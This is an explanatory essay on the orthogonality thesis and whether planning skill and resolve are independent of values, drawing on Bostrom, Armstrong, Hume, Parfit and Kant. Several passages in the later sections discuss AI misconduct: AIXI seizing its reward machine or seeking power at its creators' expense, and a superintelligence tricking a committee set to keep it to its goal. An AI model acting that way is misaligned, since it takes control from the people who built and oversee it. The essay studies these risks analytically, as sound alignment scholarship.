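# Whether rationality and willingness to act are independent of the values they serve

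## What the independence claim says

The independence claim is the view that an agent's skill at reaching its goals, and its readiness to act on them, do not determine what those goals are. It comes partly from David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act unless a desire joins them. The best-known recent version is the orthogonality thesis, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a paper on the goals very intelligent machines might have. The question also applies to people, since schools, armies, charities and ministries all make them more capable, usually without asking what each person will do with the extra ability.

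Suppose two organisers work in the same province, one running a vaccination campaign and the other running the expulsion of a minority. Both draw up lists of households, hire lorries, win over local officials, work out which villages will resist and keep a reserve in case something goes wrong. Both press on through bad weather, threats and colleagues' objections. They are equally skilled and equally determined, and someone who saw only their timetables and fuel budgets would struggle to tell which was which.

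### The terms

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means. For both organisers, getting lorries is an instrumental goal. Her final goal is for children not to fall ill, and his is a province without the minority.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) calls anyone who adopts suitable means to her ends instrumentally rational, and much of the entry concerns a minimal standard of coherence. A person falls short of that standard when she intends an end, believes she will reach it only if she also intends a certain means, and still does not intend the means. An organiser who intends to vaccinate the province and knows that this will take a plan for cold storage, but makes none, is incoherent in this way. Someone who is wrong about how to reach his end can still meet the standard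 if his intentions fit his mistaken beliefs. Bostrom has in mind skill at prediction, planning and the choice of means, which comes in degrees and which the two organisers share.

Capability is broader than instrumental rationality. It covers everything an agent can bring about through instrumental rationality, knowledge and resources together, so an organiser who loses her budget loses capability even though her skill stays the same. Willingness to act is readiness to carry out a plan despite doubt, sacrifice, risk or objection, and decisiveness is how quick and firm that readiness is. A trait is value-neutral if it can serve good and bad final goals equally well.

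People use the word "fanatic" loosely. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on mass atrocities and their implications for the future, defines fanatics by a combination of three traits: absolute certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including violence. Each trait comes in degrees, and the most dangerous people are high on all three. Someone who hates a group may change his mind if he is uncertain, and will do little about his hatred if he is unwilling to use violence. The expulsion organiser is a fanatic if he is sure of the minority's guilt, regards them as enemies by nature, and would do anything to be rid of them. An official who books the same lorries because his ministry told him to is not a fanatic, though he does much the same harm to the families on them.

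Strong conviction does not make a fanatic either. The essay's example is Martin Luther King Jr., whose views were radical for their time but who stayed open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and opposed violence. The vaccination organiser can likewise be as determined as anyone and still halt the campaign on the day she learns that a batch is contaminated. (Decision theorists have a separate use of "fanaticism", for letting tiny chances of enormous payoffs dominate a choice. It has nothing to do with hatred or violence.)

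### Bostrom's wording

Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal means at right angles, as on a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, where each point stands for an agent that could exist. In other words, he says, "more or less any level of intelligence could in principle" accompany "more or less any final goal".

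"More or less" in that sentence allows for combinations that fail for fairly mundane reasons. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. "In principle" limits the thesis to what could exist. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligent machine a goal of their choosing, even if they already knew how to build the intelligence.

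Sources define the strong and weak versions of the thesis differently. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong reading, on which nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any given environment, from a weak reading, on which each such pairing is possible in at least one environment. If a country's examiners could read people's aims and admitted only the benevolent to any kind of training, no skilled organiser of expulsions could arise there. This would refute the strong reading but not the weak one. In Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, the weak form is that some possible design would produce an agent with a given achievable goal. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unusually hard to build. Both forms are about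 which minds could exist, and Arbital states that accepting the thesis doesn't commit anyone to the view that all moralities are equally justified. The arguments for both forms depend on what planning consists of, which the next section discusses.

### Why "intelligence" and not "rationality"

Bostrom deliberately wrote "intelligence" rather than "rationality", because some philosophers build good or sensible ends into the meaning of "rational". On their view, a person with bad enough ends is not rational, however well he plans. Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a future Tuesday. This man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because he needs only the weaker point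 that the preference is not unintelligent. The man could still plan very well, for example by booking all his painful operations for Tuesdays.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same split with a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. If he intends to press it, his attitudes cohere. Theories that base reasons on an agent's desires imply that he also ought to press it, but theories that base them on what is independently valuable presumably do not. The expulsion organiser is in the same position. Philosophers can disagree about whether he is fully rational, but the answer doesn't affect whether the villages are emptied.

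Bostrom's reason for the choice is similar. He wants to predict what powerful systems would do, and skill is the useful quantity for that. He even allows that there may be objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them. His thesis would still hold if an agent could plan impeccably while lacking whatever faculty is needed to grasp them fully. Arbital makes the point about skill more bluntly: a machine that can build structures around stars is just as powerful if a definition denies it the word "intelligent".

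"Rationality" can also mean respect for evidence and argument, which causes further confusion. In the comments on *long term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one reader cited the Frankfurt School, a group of twentieth-century social theorists, for the idea that reason reduced to calculation had become an instrument of industrial killing. A co-author of the essay replied that this confuses two meanings of the word. The Nazis used trains and bureaucracy efficiently, but they also burned books and put the leader's intuition above all evidence. The independence claim concerns only efficiency in carrying out an aim. The expulsion organiser has to be right about road conditions, but he can be wildly wrong about the people he is deporting.

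Defining intelligence as instrumental skill limits how the thesis can be used in arguments. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence but doubt it for general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes the ability to reconsider one's goals. They object that the standard argument for catastrophe from AI needs general intelligence in one premise and instrumental intelligence in another. This objection doesn't refute Bostrom's sentence, but it does mean that an argument using the thesis must keep the same meaning of "intelligence" throughout. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) addresses the problem by calling the judgement of goals "wisdom", and points out that most definitions of artificial general intelligence describe capability without mentioning what the system is for.

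### Three claims under one name

People who say that ability is independent of values may mean any of the following claims. Evidence for one is rarely evidence for another.

The possibility claim is that an agent can combine any level of capability with any final goals. This is roughly Bostrom's thesis, extended from intelligence to capability. One clear example of a pairing shows that it is possible. To refute the claim, someone would have to show that some large class of pairings cannot occur.

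The correlation claim is that, among agents that actually arise, capability is not strongly correlated with how good their goals are. It concerns frequencies, so whether it is true depends on how agents come about, including who raises them, who trains them and what those people want. It also requires a ranking of goals from worse to better, since goals have no natural order.

The practical claim is that capability deserves support whatever values it serves. This is a judgement about what to do, so facts about which minds are possible or common cannot establish it without a further premise about value.

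An invented example shows how the possibility claim can be true while the correlation and practical claims are false. Suppose a country has a thousand organisers, half of them skilled and half unskilled. Fifty of the unskilled and five of the skilled would run an expulsion if they had the chance. The possibility claim is true for this pairing because five people combine high skill with that goal. The correlation claim is false because one in ten of the unskilled organisers would expel people, compared with one in a hundred of the skilled. The practical claim is false because people who object to expulsions have no reason to give those five better maps, even though the other 495 skilled organisers would not expel anyone.

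*a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, a forum essay about this confusion, partly blames the word "orthogonal", which many readers of statistics take to mean "uncorrelated". Stuart Armstrong's *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* invites that reading when it defines the term as "varying independently of each other, to some extent". The essay also reports two informal polls of readers. In the first, 14 of 16 chose the answer that the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In the second, which was reworded, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and the essay acknowledges that the first wording was ambiguous and that a comment may have influenced the second result. Stronger evidence of confusion comes from a published cost-effectiveness study that, by the essay's account, called an artificial intelligence's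 goals "essentially arbitrary" and cited Bostrom for it. Bostrom's thesis doesn't support that claim. If nearly all developers want machines with humane goals, and such goals are not much harder to instil than others, most machines could turn out humane even though every other combination of intelligence and goals remained possible.

Critics also confuse the two claims, but in the opposite direction. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls scenarios of runaway machines highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation of intelligence from values. It argues that evolved intelligence is loaded with values from the start, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This argument concerns how minds arise, so it bears on the correlation claim but barely affects the possibility claim. It also doesn't show that these values are good, since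 an organism's need to survive is compatible with a great deal of cruelty to its neighbours.

### The fanatic objection

Whatever appeal the practical claim has comes from the inference that handing out skill does no harm, because skill is only a tool and tools are neither good nor bad. The fanatic objection is that neutrality supports the opposite conclusion, because if skill is neutral, giving it to someone with unacceptable goals makes things worse.

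A crude model shows why. Let *c* be an agent's capability and *v* the worth of each unit of success at its goals, positive for vaccination and negative for expulsion. The value of what the agent brings about is *c* × *v*, so raising capability by *d* changes that value by *d* × *v*. Neutrality means that raising *c* does not change *v*, so a training course that helps one organiser save more children would help the other drive out more families. If everyone's capability rises by *d*, the total value changes by *d* times the sum of everyone's *v*, and a few very negative values can outweigh many modest positive ones.

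Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, argue that the sum is at risk in this way. Even if only a tiny fraction of humanity wants to cause mass harm, a large population is bound to contain some such people, and science keeps giving them more powerful means. They add that harming is easier than helping, and give an example that fits the vaccination organiser. Smallpox killed 300 million people in the twentieth century. Eradicating it took a World Health Organization programme that ran from 1967 to 1977, had to reach every country, including the worst governed, and depended on sophisticated medical research. Spreading it deliberately would take less time and less knowledge. This is a good case for thinking that attack is easier than protection, at least for infectious disease. It does not settle whether greater ability does more harm than good overall, as Persson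 and Savulescu acknowledge. They conclude here that scientific progress is worse in one respect, and they want research to continue, with part of it directed at improving people's motives.

Their opponent John Harris, in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, thinks they are pessimistic to the point of paranoia. According to *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of this debate, he regards greater cognitive ability as the best prospect of defence against disaster. This position is close to the practical claim but does not quite commit him to it. He also holds that moral improvement must consist largely of cognitive improvement, so on his view *v* changes when *c* increases.

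In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson grants that a superintelligence devoted to paperclips could exist, but he also rejects the assumption that ability and goals are unconnected in practice. Anyone who holds it, he argues, has to prefer that people who don't share their values stay ignorant, and can no longer regard education as a means of moral improvement. Aaronson believes education does improve people morally, and credits it with helping to abolish slavery and emancipate women. An unwelcome implication does not make a view false, so his argument is only as strong as this historical evidence. He makes an exception for A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who sold nuclear technology abroad, writing that the world would surely have been better if Khan had never learned how to build the bomb. That exception is consistent with education improving most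 people who receive it.

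## Why planning ability can serve any goal

The argument for the possibility claim rests on dividing a planner into three parts. A model of the world predicts the likely results of each possible action, a search procedure goes through the available plans, and a utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the planner wants it. The planner adopts the plan whose results score highest on average. Its final goals enter only through the utility function, so replacing that function would change the planner's aim but leave the model and the search working as before, and it would plan equally well.

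### The formula

Decision theorists call the average score of an act its expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines it in a way that comes to this:

EU(*A*) = Σ P(*o* if *A*) × U(*o*)

Here *A* is an act, such as sending lorries over the mountain road, and *o* is one of its possible outcomes. P(*o* if *A*) is the probability of that outcome if the planner does *A*, and U(*o*) is the outcome's utility. The sign Σ means multiplying these two numbers for every possible outcome and adding up the results. The planner does this for each available act and chooses the one with the largest total.

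The encyclopedia's example is a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Suppose she assigns a utility of 5 to staying dry while carrying it, 0 to getting wet, and 10 to staying dry with her hands free. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. Now suppose the three utilities are 4, 2 and 8. She ranks the outcomes in the same order, but getting wet is less bad compared with the others. Taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4, and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she leaves it. She uses the same forecast and the same method of calculation in both cases, and decides differently only because the strength of her preferences has changed.

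The formula puts no moral limit on U. Most decision theorists now treat utility as a measure of what the agent prefers, and those preferences need not be selfish or kind. Someone may prefer to die rather than let his child die, and U could be the number of children vaccinated or the number of families expelled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the subject as a minimal account of rationality, which leaves aside what anyone ought to value.

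Expected utility is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but it has critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rival theories, lists four problems: infinite value, goods that people cannot compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. These problems give reason to doubt that the theory fits every sensible planner, but they don't obviously support the view that planning favours good ends. A planner who gives extra weight to the worst outcome departs from expected utility theory, yet he can do this whether he is planning vaccinations or expulsions.

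### Two goals and one forecast

Suppose a river will flood either the north or the south valley tonight, with equal probability, and an official can send rescue boats to only one. Official A wants the boats in the valley that floods. Official B wants the people in the flooded valley to drown, so he wants the boats in the valley that stays dry. Each assigns a utility of 1 to the result he wants and 0 to the other.

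| | North floods | South floods |
|---|---|---|
| Boats go north | A scores 1, B scores 0 | A scores 0, B scores 1 |
| Boats go south | A scores 0, B scores 1 | A scores 1, B scores 0 |

Both officials receive the same forecast, which is right six times in ten. Tonight's forecast is for the north valley. For A, sending the boats north has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and sending them south has an expected utility of 0.4, so he sends them north. For B, these utilities are reversed, so he sends the boats south, and his expected utility is also 0.6. If a new river gauge makes the forecast right nine times in ten, each official's expected utility rises to 0.9.

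The gauge is therefore worth exactly as much to B as to A. But B's decisions get worse by A's standard as the forecast improves. B puts the boats in the valley A considers right 40% of the time with the old forecast and 10% with the new one.

These two goals are exact opposites, but the point holds for any utility function over the same acts and floods. An official with the better forecast could make it as inaccurate as the old one by reversing it at random three times in eight, since it would then be right 0.9 × 5/8 + 0.1 × 3/8 = 0.6 of the time. So whatever he wants, he can achieve anything with the new forecast that he could with the old one. He may gain nothing, for example if he wants the boats in the north valley regardless of the flood. He can lose only if obtaining the forecast takes resources, if he minds knowing, or if other people react to his having it, for instance by fleeing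 when they hear how good his information is.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects that this reasoning assumes what it should prove. Classical decision theory starts by separating what an agent knows from what it values, so the two will come out independent. The objection is fair when the formula is used as evidence about people or animals. Someone who has spent ten years learning about cold storage for vaccines would not immediately be as good at organizing deportations, because much of her knowledge is specific to her work. The formula does show that nothing in planning itself prevents replacing one goal with another. Whether it also applies to minds without a separate utility function needs further argument.

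### Hume on reason and ends

The idea that reasoning finds means and does not set ends is much older than decision theory. Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Mathematics, he says, affects what people do only by helping them work out causes and effects. For example, a merchant adds up his accounts with someone to learn what sum will pay his debt. Knowing what causes what matters to a person only if he already cares about one of the causes or effects.

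Hume argues that because reason cannot start an action by itself, it cannot hold back a desire either. Stopping a desire takes an opposing impulse, and anything that could produce one could also start an action. He therefore says that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume also argues from the nature of desires. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way. Anger and thirst represent nothing, so they cannot conflict with the truth, and in his view only a conflict with the truth is contrary to reason. So a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is not making an error of reasoning.

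Hume allows that people can loosely call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a false belief, or when someone chooses means that won't work. The desire gives way once the person sees his mistake, as when someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious learns that it isn't. Similarly, a chemist's report might end the expulsion organiser's campaign if he wants the minority gone only because he believes they poisoned the wells. If he wants them gone for its own sake, the report would discredit one of his slogans without changing his goal.

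Hume also explains why people mistake some desires for conclusions of reason. These desires, which include benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that people hardly feel them. A doctor who thinks clearly and acts kindly may believe that her thinking made her kind, but on Hume's account she wanted to be kind from the start.

### If Hume is wrong

If Hume is right that beliefs never motivate by themselves, one objection to the orthogonality thesis fails. The objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to believe certain things, such as that expulsions are wrong, and that these beliefs would then change what it wanted. Philosophers still dispute Hume's theory, but Bostrom gives three ways the thesis could be true without it.

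Even if some moral beliefs can motivate people by themselves, Bostrom suggests that an intelligent agent may have other desires strong enough to outweigh them. Someone organising the expulsion of a minority from a province might believe that it is wrong and feel some reluctance, but carry on because his desire to remove the minority is stronger. An agent could also be highly intelligent without holding the motivating beliefs. To predict who will hide their neighbours, the organiser has to know that many villagers think expulsion is wrong, but he doesn't have to agree with them. Bostrom also suggests that someone could build a system so unlike a human that nothing in it works as a belief or a desire. We could then predict little about its behaviour from a theory of how beliefs motivate people.

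Overriding desires are the easiest of these to accept, since people often do what they believe is wrong. But that explanation implies that moral beliefs have some motivating force, and even a weak force could produce a correlation across many agents. The suggestion that an agent might lack the relevant beliefs is more contentious at very high levels of intelligence, because a mind that understands nearly everything else would have to miss any moral facts that would motivate it. A later section discusses this problem.

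### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) uses the man with no concern for future Tuesdays to challenge Hume's followers. The man has no false beliefs. He knows that the operation will hurt more on Tuesday, that he himself will feel the pain, and that Tuesday is only a name in a conventional calendar, so neither of Hume's loose senses of "unreasonable" applies. Parfit still calls the man's preference for the Tuesday operation irrational, because the fact that a pain will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to choose it.

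The expected-utility formula applies easily to Parfit's man, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Suppose an operation would cause ten units of pain on Tuesday or one unit on Wednesday. Most people would assign these options utilities of −10 and −1 and choose Wednesday. His utilities are 0 and −1, so he chooses Tuesday. Parfit says that the man cares about his pain in the normal way once Tuesday arrives. A good planner in his position would foresee wanting to cancel that morning, and might pay a nonrefundable deposit to discourage himself from doing so.

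Philosophers disagree about how strange a man would be if he didn't care about his pain on future Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replies to Sharon Street, who pictured him as detached from his Tuesday pain, as a monk might be from the heat of burning coals. Such a man doesn't suffer in the ordinary sense, so his choices look less foolish. The reply proposes a test in which he would not be detached from the pain. A machine could give him intense suffering on a Tuesday while he believes it is Wednesday, or moderate suffering on a real Wednesday. If he really is indifferent to Tuesdays, he picks the intense suffering, which seems as irrational as ever. But even if the reply is right, the fault is in his preferences rather than his planning.

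In another of Parfit's cases, a man gives generously to flood victims who live less than a mile from his home and nothing to those a quarter of a mile further out. Parfit calls this irrational because the line is arbitrary. But he also says that a person with no concern for others may be deplorable without being irrational, and that it is not irrational to care more about one's own community. Peculiar goals are therefore more likely to fail his test than wicked ones, and the expulsion organiser might pass it by being consistently indifferent to the minority. Parfit leaves open a stronger view, that reason requires everyone to care about other people's needs, and the organiser would fail that requirement.

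### Armstrong's argument from theoretical agents

Many agents have no separate utility function that could be replaced. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, counts neural networks and humans among them, but argues that the thesis still applies to them. He defends a restricted version: highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not impossibly complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He concentrates on high intelligence because a clever agent can always be made stupider. He argues first for agents that exist only in theory, then for human-level AI that people might build, and finally for AI that surpasses humans.

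The main theoretical agent is AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI starts by considering every environment a computer program could simulate, including every rule for assigning rewards, and treats simpler ones as more probable. After each observation it revises the probabilities, then takes the actions with the highest expected total reward across all the environments it still considers possible. It explores when the information is likely to increase later rewards, and stops when it is sure enough. No one can build AIXI, because no computer program can do the calculation exactly.

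Armstrong points out that any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal, and that AIXI pursues whatever signal it gets. He calls AIXI the best agent in theory. Genewein and colleagues say more precisely that no other agent gets a higher expected reward averaged over all environments, with simpler ones counting for more, but that AIXI can do badly in a particular environment. The average also depends on the starting probabilities given to the environments. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proved that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure of intelligence that uses different starting probabilities. This undermines the claim that AIXI is the best agent, but it gives no reason to think that good goals are easier to plan for than bad ones.

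A reward signal is also different from a goal. An AIXI rewarded for each vaccinated child would be trying to get rewards, and might get more of them by seizing the machine that issues them. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) raises a similar worry, that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose. The paper replaces the reward with a utility function over the agent's whole history of actions and observations, and proves that a best policy exists for every continuous utility function. Roughly, a utility function is continuous if it gives nearly equal scores to any two histories that are identical for long enough before they diverge. This proof fits *General purpose intelligence*, an earlier draft of Armstrong's paper, better than it fits the later version, because the draft put the AIXI step in terms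 of utility functions.

Wyeth and Hutter also describe a goal that has no best policy. An agent can press a button once. If it presses at step *t*, it gets 1 − 1/*t*, and if it never presses, it gets nothing. Pressing one step later always gets more, so every plan can be improved on. This is an exception to the idea that a perfect planner exists for any goal, but a small one, because a planner can still be extremely good at this goal. An agent that presses at step 1,000, for example, gets 0.999.

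To get from impossible agents to real ones, Armstrong imagines giving an AIXI-like super-agent the task of designing an agent that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. If the super-agent succeeded, its design would describe the real-world agent he is looking for. But even a super-agent can't design something physically impossible, so the thought experiment doesn't establish on its own that such a design exists.

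Armstrong's stronger point is that anyone who denies the thesis has to believe there is a goal *G* such that no efficient agent with that goal could exist in the real world. It follows that a human society would fail to build one even with a million years, vast resources and every incentive to succeed, and that neither training by rewards nor evolution could produce one. A rich and determined society that took up *G* as its own aim would also have to fail. Armstrong adds that moral scruples need not stop the builders, since a powerful being might threaten to destroy them unless they produced a design, while promising that no one would ever use it. According to the earlier draft, people may assume the theoretical thesis until someone names such a goal and argues strongly for it.

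This burden is fair for the goals that matter most here. States have organised expulsions efficiently, so nobody can plausibly offer expulsion as the missing *G*. Armstrong's list of scientists who behaved appallingly includes Shirō Ishii, who directed Japan's biological warfare research in the Second World War. For goals that no person or society has ever pursued, the argument creates a presumption that a good objection could still overturn.

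### From theory to machines people could build

Armstrong's second step concerns AI with about human ability. He assumes that people can build such an AI and argues that they could then give it almost any goal. An AI could have any goal that a person has ever had, most directly if engineers made a digital copy of that person's brain. Human goals already range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and designers could go further by rewarding increasingly extreme behaviour. They could also build what he calls an anti-agent, whose only goal is to frustrate someone else's. Official B, with his boats in the dry valley, is an anti-agent to official A.

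Some of Armstrong's methods work by coercion. A person with a gun to his head will do almost anything, and the gun doesn't make him less intelligent. Armstrong proposes combining the gunman and the victim in one program, in which a simple monitor measures progress towards a goal and punishes the rest of the system when it makes no progress. He compares this to a job in a bureaucracy, and mentions employees who have organised the logistics of genocide for their wages.

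One could object that the threatened part still wants only to avoid punishment, so its final goal never changed. By Armstrong's loose test, a system has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. The program as a whole then has the monitor's goal, even though the part that does the thinking doesn't share it. This is enough to predict what the program will do, but it is weaker evidence that a single mind could want that goal for its own sake.

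The last step is about superhuman AI, where Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable, because the process of building such a system might rule out some goals. He uses "convergence" for the possibility that every superintelligence people design would end up with one of a small set of goals, and "incompleteness" for the weaker possibility that large categories of goals would be out of reach. Against convergence, he argues that designers who wanted a particular goal would try hard to preserve it, so the system's goal would have to drift even though they had anticipated this and tried to prevent it.

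He also argues from oracles, AI systems that only answer questions but do so with superhuman accuracy. Suppose someone connects an oracle to a human-level AI with goal *G*. The human-level AI asks what would follow from each course of action and chooses the one that best serves *G*. The pair would then pursue *G* with superhuman foresight. To reject this argument, a critic would have to claim that nobody could build an oracle, or that its predictions would fail when the wrong kind of agent asked for them. The argument is good because the oracle makes the predictions while the human-level AI supplies the goal. However, the pair can only choose among plans that the human-level AI thinks of asking about, unless the oracle also suggests plans.

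Armstrong acknowledges weaknesses in his case. One of his arguments relies on a committee of human-level AIs to keep a superintelligence to a chosen goal, and he accepts that the argument fails if the superintelligence can trick any committee. He considers his case against incompleteness weaker than his case against convergence. He thinks his arguments make the restricted thesis more likely for agents that people could build, but he does not claim to have proved it.

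### The exceptions

Armstrong writes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. Most of the exceptions he and Bostrom give concern memory or goals that refer to the agent's own mind.

A simple system may lack both the memory and the processing power for a complicated goal. Bostrom adds that an agent may not count as having a goal unless the goal is properly connected to how it makes decisions, which takes processing power. A thermostat, for example, couldn't want a just society. Armstrong extends this to goals so complicated that they would cripple any agent, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down, or one that the agent needs twenty years to look up each time.

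Bostrom describes an agent that urgently wants to be stupid. Its intelligence would only help it ruin itself faster, and Armstrong doubts that an agent with that goal could have become intelligent in the first place. Armstrong also mentions an agent that wants to impress people who would like it to be less efficient, and one that wants to prove a statement defined in terms of the smarter being it might become. A later section discusses the wider question of whether goals last in agents that can modify themselves.

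None of these exceptions rules out a goal because it is cruel. The goal "a province without the minority" is short, easy to store, and does not refer to the organiser's intelligence. If memory limits favour any goals, they favour simple ones. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand or calculates digits of pi than one with human-like values.

### What a possibility proof leaves open

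The flood example shows that a good forecaster can want people to drown. It doesn't show whether such forecasters are one in a billion or the majority, so it doesn't help settle the correlation claim.

Writers on AI sometimes move from saying that intelligent systems could lack beneficial goals to predicting that they will. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, explain Bostrom's thesis and then write that beneficial goals "will not emerge automatically" as a system gets smarter. The thesis supports only the weaker claim that such goals need not emerge. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws a more cautious conclusion. It takes the thesis to mean that high intelligence guarantees no particular final goal, and argues that if agents with most possible goals would tend to seek power, people shouldn't be extremely confident, before deploying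 an intelligent system, that it won't seek power.

Bostrom thinks that people can often predict an agent's goals even if the thesis is true. If competent designers set out to give a machine a certain goal, it will probably have that goal, and a digital copy of a person may inherit that person's motives. Armstrong likewise expects a particular team to build the first advanced AI systems, using particular methods and aiming at a narrow range of goals. For such a team, he says, the thesis is mainly a warning that making a system intelligent is not enough to make its goals good. How often a team would give its systems the goals it intended depends on how well its methods work, and judging that requires evidence from real systems.

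## Whether willingness to act is also neutral

A planner can work out how to do something and then not do it. The expulsion organiser's lists and lorries harm nobody until he uses them, so the damage he does depends on his resolve as well as his skill. Willingness to act has several parts, and at least one of them is a judgement about whose losses matter. Resolve is therefore not as neutral as planning, though it can look that way because both organisers press on through the same storms.

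### Courage in a bad cause

Immanuel Kant argues in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that only a good will is good without qualification. Intelligence, courage and perseverance are good in many ways, but they can do great harm in someone whose will is bad. Kant applies this even to self-control and calm reflection, which ancient philosophers had praised without reservation. He writes that coolness makes a scoundrel far more dangerous and also more abominable in our eyes.

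Coolness makes an expulsion organiser more dangerous because he will empty more villages if he stays calm at the first roadblock than if he panics. It is harder to see why coolness should also make him more abominable, since it doesn't change what he wants. Perhaps the reason is that someone who does terrible things calmly has shown what he is prepared to choose, and can't plead, as he might after a rage, that he wasn't himself.

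Peter Geach, in *The Virtues* (1977), denies that courage in an evil cause is a virtue, and would rather not call it courage at all. Philippa Foot takes a middle position in the title essay of *Virtues and Vices* (1978). She imagines a killer who must face real danger to commit a sordid murder for gain. She thinks it sounds wrong to call the murder a courageous act, though it plainly took courage. She argues that courage is a virtue but does not operate as one in the murderer, just as a substance can be a poison without acting as one everywhere. Foot treats wisdom differently, because a wise person has to know which ends are worth pursuing, while a clever person can use cleverness for any end.

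Geach and Foot would both predict that an expulsion organiser who has walked through gunfire before will do it again. They disagree about whether to praise the trait. Their disagreement would matter for prediction only if courage came with good judgement about what is worth a risk, so that training recruits in courage also gave them better goals. Whether it does is a question about psychology, which the meaning of the word "courage" can't settle.

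### A rule for when to act

A simple rule helps to separate the parts of willingness. An agent acts if

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L* + *r*

Here *p* is the agent's confidence that the plan will work, *G* is the gain if it does, and *L* is the loss the agent counts if it doesn't. Plain reluctance, *r*, covers the nerves, inertia or habit of caution that the agent must overcome before doing anything. Rearranging the rule shows that the agent acts when *p* is greater than (*L* + *r*) / (*G* + *L*).

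Suppose the vaccination organiser could reach a village two days sooner by sending hired drivers across a frozen lake. She puts the gain at 10. If the ice breaks, the drivers will drown, and she counts that loss as 40. If she has no other reluctance to act, she sends them only when she is more than 80% confident that the ice will hold. A colleague who wants the children vaccinated just as much, but counts the drivers' deaths as 5, needs to be only more than one-third confident. If both believe the ice has a 60% chance of holding, only the colleague sends the drivers.

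People might call the colleague bolder, but her boldness consists entirely of caring less about the drivers. The weight someone gives to other people's losses is a value, so this part of willingness isn't neutral, even when it serves a good cause.

| Organiser | *G* | *L* | *r* | Acts when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the drivers' deaths in full | 10 | 40 | 0 | 0.80 |
| The same, with some reluctance | 10 | 40 | 5 | 0.90 |
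| Counts the deaths at one-eighth | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| The same, with some reluctance | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.67 |
| Values success eight times as much | 80 | 40 | 0 | 0.33 |
| The same, with some reluctance | 80 | 40 | 5 | 0.38 |

An organiser who counts the deaths in full but values success eight times as much also acts at one in three. Someone who saw only her decision to cross could not tell whether she valued the vaccine highly or cared little about the drivers' lives. Knowing whether she paid for life jackets would help show which it was.

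If the organiser drives the lorry herself and counts her own death as 5, the arithmetic is the same, but most people would now call her brave. This kind of courage is closer to neutral than ruthlessness is. Someone organising an expulsion can also put a low value on his own life, and we can infer little from that about what he wants.

Overconfidence about facts is a failure of instrumental rationality. If the careful organiser believes that the ice has a 90% chance of holding when the true figure is 60%, she sends the drivers, and by her own valuation the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 40 = −10. A better ice report would correct her mistake, but it could not correct someone's confidence that his cause is just. If *p* includes that confidence and reaches 1, the loss disappears from the rule, and the agent acts whenever *G* is greater than *r*. Someone who gives full weight to everyone's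 losses, but is certain that he is right, can then act as if those losses didn't matter to him.

The rule also leaves out harm that the agent does when the plan works, which has to be subtracted from *G*. The expulsion organiser's plan hurts families precisely when it succeeds, but he subtracts nothing for that harm.

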